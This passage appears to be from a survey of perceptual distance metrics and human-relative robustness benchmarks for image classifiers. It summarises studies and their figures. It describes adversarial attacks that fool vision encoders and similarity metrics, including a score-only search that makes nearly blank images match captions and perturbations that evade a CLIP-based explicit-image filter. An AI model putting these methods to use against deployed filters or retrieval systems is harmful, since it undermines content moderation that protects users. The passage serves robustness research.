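A coin toss would score 50 percent. SSIM loses its advantage over plain L2 on these distortions, while the networks cover about half the remaining gap between those two measures and another person. Fitting the weights added 0.3 to 1.5 points on the output of real image-processing programs. Retraining the entire network on the judgements lowered its agreement on that output, though it raised agreement on the kinds of distortion used in training.

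The 73.9 percent figure is not a strict upper limit, because a measure that always matched the majority's choice would score higher than a typical person. For example, if four people in five choose the left-hand patch, a measure that also chooses it scores 80 percent, whereas two randomly chosen people agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time.

Judgements of similarity also depend on which features people choose to compare. Zhang and colleagues point out that a red circle could be judged more like a red square or more like a blue circle, and neither answer is wrong. They therefore ran a second test, in which people saw two patches for a second each and said whether they were the same. Measures that did well on one test generally did well on the other (correlation 0.93), so the similarity judgements don't just reflect personal taste.

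DreamSim, from 2023, compares whole pictures and pays more attention to content. It uses three *encoders*, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Two of them are versions of CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to their captions, and the third is DINO, which learns from pictures alone. DreamSim joins the three embeddings into one list, *f*(*x*), and computes:

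*d*(*x*, *x′*) = 1 − cosine similarity of *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x′*)

The cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. DreamSim's developers fine-tuned the encoders on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people again choose which of two pictures is closer to a reference. The pictures are synthetic and differ in such things as pose, perspective, colour and the number of objects. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that DreamSim agreed with people on 96.2 percent of the NIGHTS test set, up from 90.8 percent without the fine-tuning. However, the paper describes NIGHTS as a benchmark of limited difficulty, and DreamSim scored only 73.1 percent on BAPPS, so the NIGHTS result doesn't mean that DreamSim nearly matches human judgements of similarity in general.

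### Safe regions drawn with a perceptual distance

A perceptual distance can define the safe region as a ball of pictures that look similar, rather than pictures with similar pixel values. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this with a version of LPIPS without the fitted weights. An adversarial example is then a picture that the network mislabels and that lies within an LPIPS distance *ε* of the original.

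Such a ball has a complicated shape, because a network defines it. Their strongest attack handles this much as Carlini and Wagner's does, by combining the error and the size of the change in one quantity to maximise:

(highest wrong score − correct score) − *λ* × max(0, *d*(*x*, *x′*) − *ε*)

The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows outside it, and the attack adjusts *λ* until it finds a picture inside the ball that the classifier mislabels. A second attack takes many small steps. At each step it approximates both networks as linear, moves the picture in the direction that raises the loss most for a given LPIPS distance, and pulls it back if it has left the ball.

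Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether LPIPS distance matches human judgements. They altered pictures with seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, and collected about 14,000 answers on whether a picture and its altered version were the same. The average LPIPS distance for each kind of attack, using AlexNet's activations, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. L2 distance did worse than even a distance based on an untrained network's activations. The correlation is between averages, though, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a change to one particular picture.

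*Perceptual adversarial training* uses a faster version of the attack to produce training pictures. The table compares it with ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each entry is the percentage of pictures labelled correctly. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly, the recolouring attack changes colours consistently across the picture, and the JPEG attack alters the numbers stored in a compressed file.

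| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five attacks | Strongest LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| L-infinity attacks | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| L2 attacks | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

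The perceptually trained network was trained on none of the five attacks, yet it classified 32.5 percent of the pictures correctly under all of them, compared with 12.3 percent for the next best network. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that attacks which are about equally visible have similar LPIPS distances but very different Lp distances, so a moderate LPIPS ball can cover all five, while an Lp ball would have to be enormous.

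Perceptual training protects less well against attacks inside the usual norm ball than training on those attacks does. On CIFAR-10, under L-infinity attacks bounded at 8/255, the best perceptually trained network kept 30 percent accuracy, while a network trained on L-infinity attacks kept 49 percent. A developer who knows which attack to expect is still usually better off training against it.

In the last column of the table, the strongest LPIPS attack succeeds against nearly every network on nearly every picture. Some of the altered pictures may no longer match their original labels. Laidlaw and colleagues asked people whether two pictures looked the same but didn't ask what the pictures showed, so we can't tell from their study how many of the attack's successes are real errors.

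### Fooling the distance itself

LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so an attacker can fool it as well as the classifier. *E-LPIPS* (2019) demonstrates two such attacks. The first changes a source picture to resemble an unrelated one as closely as possible, while keeping the result's LPIPS distance from the source no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. People see a different picture, but the LPIPS distance stays small. The second increases the LPIPS distance through changes that people barely see.

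The first of these errors puts pictures that people would label differently into the safe region, so a network that keeps its label for them is wrong. The second leaves out pictures that look the same as the original, so a test restricted to the region never checks them. Even the shifted 1 from the start can be left out, because LPIPS is sensitive to shifts of a single pixel.

Metrics are no safer on the two-choice test, where *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found invisible changes that reverse a metric's choice between two pictures without changing people's choice. DreamSim is especially fragile. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) found that changing only the reference picture by an L2 distance of 0.5 cut DreamSim's agreement with people from 96.2 to 46.3 percent. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that change shifts each colour value by a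 third of one brightness step. At a distance of 2, agreement fell below 1 percent.

*E-LPIPS* defends against adversarial examples by averaging LPIPS over many random transformations of the pictures. *R-LPIPS* (2023) argues that combining models in this way has failed to stop adversarial examples elsewhere, and applies adversarial training to the metric instead. Neither method guarantees robustness to adversarial examples.

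### A metric with a certificate

Ghazanfari and colleagues built LipSim to provide one. They trained an encoder with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to imitate DreamSim's embeddings, scaled its output to length 1, and then fine-tuned it on NIGHTS. The guarantee follows in three lines:

1. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine similarity is the product *f*(*x*) · *f*(*x′*), with matching entries multiplied and added up.
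2. If *x* changes by *δ*, the similarity therefore changes by (*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x*)) · *f*(*x′*), which is at most the length of *f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x*).
3. Because the Lipschitz constant is 1, that length is at most ‖*δ*‖₂.

An attacker who changes a picture by 0.1 in L2 can therefore move its LipSim distance from any other picture by at most 0.1. For the two-choice test, a similar argument gives a certified radius for the reference picture:

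certified radius = difference between the two distances / ‖*f*(*x*₀) − *f*(*x*₁)‖₂

Here *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the two candidates. If their distances from the reference are 0.30 and 0.45, and their embeddings are 0.6 apart, no change smaller than 0.25 can reverse the choice.

Obtaining the certificate lowers accuracy considerably. The version with the highest certified score at the smallest radius agreed with people on 82.9 percent of unaltered NIGHTS examples. Its answers were both correct and certified on 66.4 percent of examples at a radius of 36/255, 44.9 percent at 72/255 and 23.5 percent at 108/255. Only the 66.4 percent figure is better than the score of a metric that always chose the first candidate, which would be right about half the time and whose answer no attack could change.

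The guarantee also covers an L2 ball of pixel changes, the kind of region that perceptual distances were supposed to replace. It ensures that tiny changes don't cause large jumps in the distance, but not that the distance matches what people see.

### Robust encoders that agree better with people

Croce and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, and without a certificate. They started from existing CLIP encoders and trained them on ImageNet pictures attacked within an L-infinity radius of 4/255. One method teaches the encoder to match attacked pictures to the right class name. The other uses no labels and minimises this quantity:

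the maximum over *δ* of ‖*f*₀(*x*) − *f*(*x* + *δ*)‖₂²

*f*₀ is the original encoder and *f* the new one, so the new embedding of an attacked picture has to stay close to the original embedding of the unaltered picture. The table gives percentage agreement with people, with attacks on the reference picture. Robust CLIP here means the version trained with class names.

| Metric | NIGHTS, unaltered | NIGHTS, L-infinity 4/255 | NIGHTS, L2 of 3 | BAPPS, unaltered | BAPPS, L-infinity 4/255 |
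|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| Robust CLIP, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 | 74.7 | 29.2 |

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse on unaltered pictures, and it lowered these encoders' accuracy as classifiers. But it improved them as measures of similarity, by 5.1 points on NIGHTS, before any training on human similarity judgements. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that people cannot see and leaves those that carry meaning. That seems plausible, especially as the improvement appeared in every encoder design they tried.

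The results on BAPPS are less encouraging. Under attack, the best robust metric in the table was right on only 29.2 percent of examples, far below the 50 percent it would get by always giving the same answer. Attacks evidently overturn the finer distinctions in BAPPS more easily. LipSim's figures differ between papers. At an L2 distance of 3, Ghazanfari and colleagues report 61.8 percent agreement, while Croce and colleagues measured at most 53.1 percent, so the original test may have used a weaker attack.

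A robust distance is also useful in practice, for example in filters that detect pornographic pictures by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection. When Croce and colleagues altered explicit pictures by up to 8/255 to evade such a filter, the filter classed 89.0 percent of them as safe with an ordinary CLIP encoder and 18.6 percent with the robust encoder trained without labels. The robust encoder also recognised slightly more of the unaltered explicit pictures (92.2 against 91.6 percent).

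### Nearly blank images that match a category

All the attacks on encoders so far start from a real picture. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can start from a blank one. The program begins with a white 224 by 224 pixel canvas. It changes one randomly chosen colour value to a random new value, keeps the change only if it raises the cosine similarity to a chosen target, and repeats this step 50,000 times. It needs only the similarity score.

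For CLIP, each target was the embedding of a caption such as "a photo of a" followed by the name of an ImageNet class. DINOv3, a recent successor to DINO, takes no text input, so each target was the average embedding of 50 photographs of the class.

| Encoder | Colour values changed | Mean similarity, real photographs | Mean similarity, nearly blank images | Intended target ranked first of 1,000 |
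|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.29% | 0.267 | 0.331 | 94.1% |
| DINOv3 | 0.61% | 0.580 | 0.537 | 85.8% |

The resulting images look to people like white squares with some coloured specks, but CLIP gives them higher similarity scores for "a photo of an Irish water spaniel" and hundreds of other captions than it gives real photographs of the subjects. With DINOv3, the blank images have a higher median score than real photographs (0.637 against 0.610) but not a higher mean, because the search failed badly for some classes.

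Gupta and colleagues then mixed 1,000 of these images, one per class, into the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs and searched the collection by caption. For 32.1 percent of the captions, CLIP's top result was the blank image made for that class. With an encoder trained on medical pictures, blank images also had a higher average similarity to radiologists' reports (0.51) than the chest X-rays that the reports describe (0.41).

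The attack's images rarely fool an encoder other than the one used to make them, and compressing, blurring, cropping or resizing them tends to make the attack fail. Making an image match a particular photograph is also much harder than making it match a caption. But an operator who relies on the similarity score alone cannot detect the attack.

A picture with no content can be closer to a category than most of the category's members. For a safe region, this is an extreme form of the first *E-LPIPS* attack. Croce and colleagues' training might not prevent it, because that training covers changes of up to 4/255 to a real photograph, whereas these pictures are made by changing a few hundred values of a blank canvas by any amount.

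### Training on human similarity judgements

Another approach is to fit the encoder itself to human judgements on a large scale. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) does this with the *odd-one-out* task. People see three pictures and pick the one that fits least well, which also identifies the other two as the most similar pair. The human data consist of 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024, a preprint of the same study).

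A network's embeddings can also be used to find the odd one out of three pictures. The similarity of two pictures is the dot product of their embeddings, and a softmax turns the three similarities into each pair's probability of being the closest. If the similarities are 2.0 for a dog and a fish, 1.0 for the dog and a chair, and 0.5 for the fish and the chair, the probabilities are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The chair is therefore the odd one out with probability 0.63.

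Even millions of answers cover few of the possible triplets, so Muttenthaler and colleagues used them to train a teacher that could answer for people:

1. They took a large encoder trained on pictures and captions, and fitted a linear transformation of its embeddings to the human answers, including an estimate of how uncertain people were. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2 to 61.7 percent, where guessing gives 33.3.
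2. They sorted the ImageNet pictures into clusters by their transformed embeddings, and drew ten million triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
3. They trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities on these triplets, with a penalty for moving far from their original parameters.

The results were checked using new answers from 473 people on three kinds of triplet, each testing a different level of abstraction. The *noise ceiling* in the table is how well the other participants' majority answer predicts one person's answer.

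| Kind of triplet | Agreement before | Agreement after | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two pictures of one class, one of another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The training helps most with broad categories, such as grouping a dog and a fish together as animals. Before the training, an ordinary classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits that had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards it placed them near other animals. As in the BAPPS calculation, each network is compared with the majority answer, which is steadier than any one person's. A network can therefore score above the noise ceiling without judging similarity better than people do.

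The training also brought the networks' uncertainty closer to people's. Before it, the networks' uncertainty on broad categories had almost no correlation with how long people took to answer (−0.01 to 0.18). Afterwards, the correlation was moderate (0.48 to 0.51). This matters for uncertainty examples, where a network is uncertain about pictures that people find easy, although the task here is comparing pictures, not labelling them.

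The networks mostly learned similarity of meaning. Two photographs of different dogs should get close embeddings, even though people can easily tell the pictures apart. The distance between embeddings may help to decide whether two pictures deserve the same label, but it is a poor guide to whether a change is visible. Muttenthaler and colleagues also caution that similarity judgements may vary between individuals and cultures, and that copying people's flaws isn't always desirable.

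Robustness improved on the reported tests. Accuracy rose for every network on four benchmarks where the test pictures come from different subgroups than the training pictures, for example other breeds within the same broad class. It rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. These gains are on natural pictures and may not carry over to attacks. DreamSim was also fitted to human judgements, and an invisible change can still overturn its answers.

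## Using human performance as the standard for robustness

Even with a good perceptual distance, someone must decide how much difference a classifier should withstand. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set this limit using experiments with people. They require that a change which does not affect a person's decision should not affect the system's either. This covers far larger changes than a norm ball of radius 8/255, because people can still recognise a car through plainly visible frost, blur or noise.

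So that a program can check the requirement, Hu and colleagues define a score for the size of a change to a picture and measure how high it can get before people start to make mistakes. They then compare the network's performance on pictures changed within that range with its performance on unaltered ones.

### A score for visual change

The settings used to alter a picture are a poor guide to how much it changes for a viewer. Brightening a dark photograph can make the objects in it easier to see, while the same adjustment makes those in a bright photograph harder to see. Hu and colleagues use two image-quality measures instead. The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) is infinite when people cannot see the change. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the information a person could extract from the original remains in the altered version. It is 1 if all of it remains, 0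 if none does, and above 1 if the change improves the picture.

The *visual change* between a picture and its altered version is 0 if VSNR is infinite or VIF is above 1. In all other cases:

visual change = 1 − VIF

A frosted photograph with a VIF of 0.16 therefore has a visual change of 0.84.

To calculate VIF, a program splits both pictures into patterns of different sizes. It treats the alteration as something that fades these patterns and adds random noise, and it adds more noise to represent the limits of human vision. This works for blur, noise, frost and changes of brightness or contrast, but not for geometric changes, which move the patterns instead of fading them. Requirements that use VIF therefore cannot cover the handwritten 1 that moves sideways by one pixel, or a road sign seen from an angle.

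Hu and colleagues chose the alterations using a checklist of computer vision hazards covering problems with the light, air, object and camera. Of 50 alterations in two standard software collections, 45 matched a hazard, and 31 of those could vary smoothly from slight to severe. The experiments used eight: shifts of the red, green and blue values, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

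### Correct answers and unchanged answers

There are two versions of the requirement. *Correctness preservation* concerns accuracy:

accuracy on altered pictures with a visual change of at most *t*₁ ≥ accuracy on the originals

*Prediction preservation* concerns whether the network keeps its label, right or wrong:

share of labels kept at a visual change of at most *t*₂ ≥ share of labels kept under the slightest changes

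The limits *t*₁ and *t*₂ come from the experiments with people, and each marks the end of a *human-tolerated range*. The second requirement compares the network's behaviour with its own behaviour under the slightest changes, because it might be impossible for the network to keep every label. This requirement doesn't need correct labels, so an operator can check it on unlabelled pictures.

A network can meet one requirement and fail the other. In an example with three photographs, the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50 correctly labelled one of the three originals and two of the six brightened versions. Its accuracy stayed at one third, so it met the first requirement. It kept its label on all three slightly brightened versions but on only five of the six brightened versions overall, so it failed the second.

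Both requirements compare averages. Correctness preservation therefore allows a network to fail on pictures it used to get right, as long as it gets as many others right that it used to get wrong. This is weaker than the original idea, which was about individual decisions.

### Estimating what people tolerate

About 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, supplied the human data. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of random noise, and the worker then chose "car" or "not car". For each of the eight alterations, Hu and colleagues prepared 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet pictures, and five people labelled each picture. No worker saw more than one version of the same picture.

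The range for each alteration comes from these steps:

1. Sort the altered pictures by visual change and divide them into intervals.
2. Calculate people's accuracy in each interval, and fit a smooth curve to reduce the effect of chance.
3. Use a statistical test to find the visual change at which accuracy falls significantly below accuracy on the originals. That is *t*₁.
4. Do the same for the share of answers that match the answers on the originals, which gives *t*₂.

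| Alteration (ImageNet pictures) | Limit for correctness | Limit for predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue shifts | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For frost, a network's accuracy should therefore not fall as long as the visual change is at most 0.84, and it should keep its labels up to 0.91. (For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead of the figures in its table.)

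These limits are high. By the VIF measure, frost could remove five-sixths of the information in a photograph and people could still recognise a car about as well as before. The task was easy, though, with only two possible answers. Telling a police car from a taxi with the same amount of frost would probably be harder.

The limits also depend on the pictures. For the small, blurry photographs in CIFAR-10, both frost limits were 0.61. Within ImageNet the limits were more stable, and two random subsets with 60 percent of the pictures gave the same curves as the full set.

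The range ends where the test detects a fall in human performance, which may be after the fall begins. Suppose people are right on 95 percent of the originals and 92 percent of the pictures in some interval. With 100 answers in that interval the difference is not significant, but with 1,000 it is. A smaller experiment can therefore produce a wider range and a stricter requirement for the network, even though people's eyesight is the same.

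The short viewing time probably has the opposite effect. Hu and colleagues limited it to make the comparison fair, because the networks process a picture only once and brief viewing leaves the brain little time to process it repeatedly. But a driver can look at a car ahead for a second or more and would probably recognise it through heavier frost, so a system that met the requirement could still miss things a driver would see.

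### How 13 classifiers did

None of the 13 classifiers tested met either requirement with 95 percent confidence, and the shortfalls varied widely. Within the human-tolerated range for frost, ResNet-50's accuracy at recognising cars in ImageNet pictures fell from 99.57 to 99.07 percent, so its error rate more than doubled, from 4.3 to 9.3 pictures per 1,000. A standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 99.56 to 95.67 percent, so it made about ten times as many errors.

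The pass mark was close to impossible to reach. A network passes if the fall in its accuracy, plus 1.645 times the standard deviation of the estimate, is zero or less. For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, the fall was 0.0045 and the standard deviation 0.0061, so the total was 0.0145. The network was right on 99.53 percent of the originals, so even labelling every noisy picture correctly would have raised its accuracy by only 0.0047, probably too little to pass with that much sampling error. The size of each shortfall is therefore better evidence than the fact that every network failed. Several ImageNet networks kept their labels slightly more often than the second requirement specifies, but the estimates were too uncertain for them to pass.

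### Comparing people and networks over the whole range

A pass-or-fail test at one limit does not show how performance changes on either side of it. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, plot accuracy against visual change from 0 to 1, for people and for each network. The area under a curve is the average accuracy over the whole range, with every level of visual change weighted equally. They also plot and average the share of labels that stay the same.

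Two scores compare the curves. The *Human-Relative Model Robustness Index* (HMRI) measures how close a network comes to people, and the *Model Robustness Superiority Index* (MRSI) measures how far it exceeds them:

HMRI = 1 − (area where people are ahead) / (area under people's curve)

MRSI = (area where the network is ahead) / (area under the network's curve)

The "area where people are ahead" is the area between the two curves wherever the human curve is higher. Suppose people score 0.9 up to a visual change of 0.8 and 0.3 beyond it, while a network scores 0.7 and 0.5 over the same two ranges.

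- The area under people's curve is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78.
- The area under the network's curve is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.66.
- People are ahead by 0.2 over four-fifths of the range, an area of 0.16, so HMRI is 1 − 0.16/0.78, or about 0.79.
- The network is ahead by 0.2 over the last fifth, an area of 0.04, so MRSI is 0.04/0.66, or about 0.06.

Keeping the scores separate prevents a network's success on very noisy pictures from making up for failures on clear ones. An HMRI of 1 means the network is at least as accurate as people at every level of visual change.

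Shen and colleagues collected answers from 7,718 Mechanical Turk workers on 14 kinds of corruption. The pictures again appeared for 200 milliseconds, but this time people chose among 16 categories. The answers include about 70,000 on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on originals.

The usual benchmark for this kind of robustness is *ImageNet-C*, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies each corruption to the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures at five preset strengths. Shen and colleagues compared it with their own test, which draws the strengths at random. For the nine corruptions that both tests include, they found that ImageNet-C covers only 33 to 59 percent of the range of visual change, while their test covers 59 to 100 percent.

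The gaps in ImageNet-C can affect its rankings. Almost none of its pictures with Gaussian noise have a visual change below 0.5, so for this noise it mostly tests networks on heavy distortion. Two networks with nearly the same ImageNet-C accuracy under Gaussian noise had different averages over the full range of visual change, and the ranking of another pair was reversed.

None of the 21 networks tested matched people's accuracy over the full range of visual change. Blur produced the largest gaps. Under Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people once the visual change exceeded 0.85, and they kept their labels at least as consistently as people at every level.

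This lead under heavy noise is hard to interpret as a gain in safety. People had to choose one of the 16 categories even when they could not tell what a picture showed, so the results do not distinguish a hesitant guess from a confident mistake. In the table of disagreements that Xu, Ruan and Huang proposed, a confident answer on a picture people cannot recognize is an adversarial example. Under MRSI, the same answer counts in the network's favor if it matches the original label. For a car that has to decide whether to hand control back to the driver, correctly classifying a noisy picture is useful only if the network is also right about when to be confident.

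In the experiments, people coped equally well with Gaussian and uniform noise, but most networks did better with uniform noise when the visual change was above 0.8, a difference that the averages alone would not show. Researchers could therefore save money by reusing human results for similar-looking kinds of noise or blur, but they still need to test networks on each kind.

Retraining narrowed some of the gaps. Shen and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50 further on about 12,000 pictures with random strengths of corruption:

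| Corruption | HMRI for accuracy, before | HMRI for accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Glass blur | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Frost | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The tests used the same kinds of corruption as the retraining, so the gains may not extend to kinds the network has never met.

Even with an HMRI of 1, a network could disagree with people on many pictures. If people and the network are each right on 90 percent of pictures but fail on different ones, they disagree on 20 percent. The test can also miss rare failures. A failure that affects one picture in a million would probably not appear among the 50,000 test pictures for a corruption, but a car's camera running at 30 frames a second takes a million pictures in just over nine hours.

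### Longer viewing and newer networks

These experiments may underestimate human performance because the pictures appeared only briefly and the workers viewed them at home, unsupervised, on their own screens. Both teams screened out people who misunderstood the task or answered carelessly, but they could not control the lighting or the distance from the screen.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested people under better conditions. Nineteen students sat in a dark laboratory at a fixed distance from the screen, saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and earned a bonus for good results. They chose among 16 categories, as in Shen and colleagues' experiment, and gave 11,400 answers in total.

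Li and colleagues also designed six new distortions that are very unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, for example, and another covers it with stickers. Networks now train on huge web collections such as LAION, which already contain blurred, noisy and compressed photographs, so a high score on ImageNet-C may only mean that the network was trained on similar corruptions.

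The best networks matched or beat the best people on most of these distortions. They did far better on stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. People and networks did about equally well on the other three, though one of these breaks the picture into bent vertical lines, and people beat every network on its strongest version. So Shen and colleagues' finding that people do better does not hold for every kind of distortion, even when people have longer to look.

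The comparison is still somewhat generous to the networks. For each distortion, it compares the best of a large group of models with the best of 19 people, so the top scores may come from different networks. A very large network trained on two billion web pictures labelled 99.8 percent of the unaltered pictures correctly but only 24.6 percent of those with stickers. Training on the distortions raised accuracy on the stickered pictures to 67.4 percent, which shows that they still contained enough information to identify many of the objects.

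Networks can match people's accuracy without making the same mistakes. Li and colleagues measured the overlap with a score that is 1 when two viewers fail on the same pictures and 0 when their failures overlap no more than chance would produce. Scores between people and newer networks ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found that four robust classifiers predicted people's choices between two categories about as well as a coin toss.

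LAION-C does not include blur, the distortion for which the gap had been largest. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* that glass blur lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier built on a large general-purpose encoder by 9.4 percent. They had no human results for comparison, and glass blur also makes pictures harder for people to recognize, so it is unclear how much of that drop a person would have avoided.

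Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can still be far behind people on other visual tasks. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether they can combine local cues into a larger figure. On the same 60 items, people recognised about 67 percent of the figures, while three models each averaged 30 percent or less. Only seven people took part, but a gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance alone. These items are very different from frosted photographs of cars, and a model that does badly on them may still be a good classifier.

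### Changes that VIF cannot score

One way to include geometric and other unusual changes is to grade a distortion by its effect on people instead of its effect on the pixels. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, convert each accuracy *p* to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and calculate:

score = (mean for distorted pictures − mean for undistorted pictures) / standard deviation for undistorted pictures

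If people's accuracy falls from 95 to 80 percent, the converted value falls from 2.94 to 1.39. Dividing this change by a standard deviation of 0.4 gives a score of −3.9. A rotation and a blur with the same score are equally hard for people, even though VIF could measure only the blur.

The scores for 65 combinations of distortion and strength in existing data fell into four groups. In the hardest group, people did no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues consider these pictures less useful for comparing people with networks, but an average over the whole range of visual change can include many pictures that nobody can read. In the next hardest group, people often still did better than the networks on blurred pictures, which fits Shen and colleagues' results.

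However, the score describes a whole set of pictures and requires human answers for every set, whereas a program can calculate VIF for a single new picture instantly. Each combination had only four participants, so individual scores could be noticeably inaccurate.

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses people only to check that a changed picture still shows the right object. Its 14 realistic changes include snow, fog, sandstorms and artistic styles. A diffusion model, a program that creates pictures from text, generates the scenes. For every class and every change, Dünkel and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights that pushes the model towards, say, a snowier version. Multiplying these weights by a larger number makes the snow heavier but leaves the object and its surroundings roughly in place.

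For each picture, the benchmark records the *failure point*, the lowest strength of an effect at which a classifier gives a wrong label. Failures built up gradually as snow increased, but many failures under the cartoon style occurred at about the same strength, possibly because the classifiers switched to the ImageNet class "comic book". The rankings of more than 40 classifiers also changed with the strength of some effects, which an average over all strengths would not show. For example, a standard vision transformer did better than competing classifiers on slightly painterly pictures and worse on strongly painterly ones.

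Generated pictures sometimes no longer contain their object. In a test, a filter based on two encoders removed 88 percent of such pictures, along with 12 percent of the good ones. A study with human viewers found that about 1 percent of the pictures in the final benchmark did not show the intended class. This error rate is acceptable for comparing classifiers that fail often, but if a classifier failed on only 2 percent of the pictures, these faulty pictures could account for half of its failures.

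The benchmark also does not specify the range of image changes that humans tolerate. It can show that one classifier handles more snow than another, but not whether either handles as much as a human driver does. Because the diffusion model learned from biased data, adding snow may also change other things in the scene, so the snow is not always the cause of a failure on these images.

### Testing whether people notice an attack

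An attacker can also alter colours, textures or whole objects without staying inside any norm ball. Developers of these unrestricted attacks often claim that people cannot see the changes. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard way to test this claim and applies it to six attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models.

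Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. They first had to pass a colour-vision test and show that they could tell edited photographs from originals. They then rated 50 real ImageNet pictures and 50 attacked ones from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with six attention checks mixed in. Of 599 people invited, 346 gave usable ratings.

In the first experiment, 17 of 128 people failed the colour-vision test, although all of them had declared that they were not colour-blind. Some were probably careless. Crowd studies without such screening may include many answers from colour-blind or careless participants.

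The analysis avoids the weakness in the way Hu and colleagues set their limits. A test that finds no significant difference between real and attacked pictures may simply have too few ratings. Fazlija and colleagues therefore require positive evidence that the two averages differ by no more than 0.2 points. Every attack failed by a wide margin:

| Attack | Share of pictures on which it fooled the network | Mean rating, real pictures | Mean rating, attacked pictures | Difference |
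|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

The attack that fooled the network most often was also the easiest for participants to spot. AdvPP was the hardest to spot, and it also made participants less sure about the real pictures. The network was hard to fool because it had adversarial training, and the attacks might need less visible changes to fool one without it.

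Participants were looking for signs of editing, which security guards and drivers don't normally do. They also rated whether a picture looked modified, not what it showed. A car recolored an odd shade of red is still a car, so a network that mislabels it fails by Hu and colleagues' standard, however obvious the change. ACA's pictures are less clear-cut because they often only vaguely resemble the originals, and people might label some of them differently.

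A study of one attack costs about £215, so Fazlija and colleagues also looked for automatic substitutes. OpenAI's GPT-4o could rate a full set of pictures for about $5. It rated 95 percent of Natural Color Fool's pictures as modified but only 29 percent of AdvPP's. A ranking that combined eight standard image-quality measures put Natural Color Fool first for realism, although people had found it the most obvious of the six attacks.

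## Whether robust classifiers categorise images as people do

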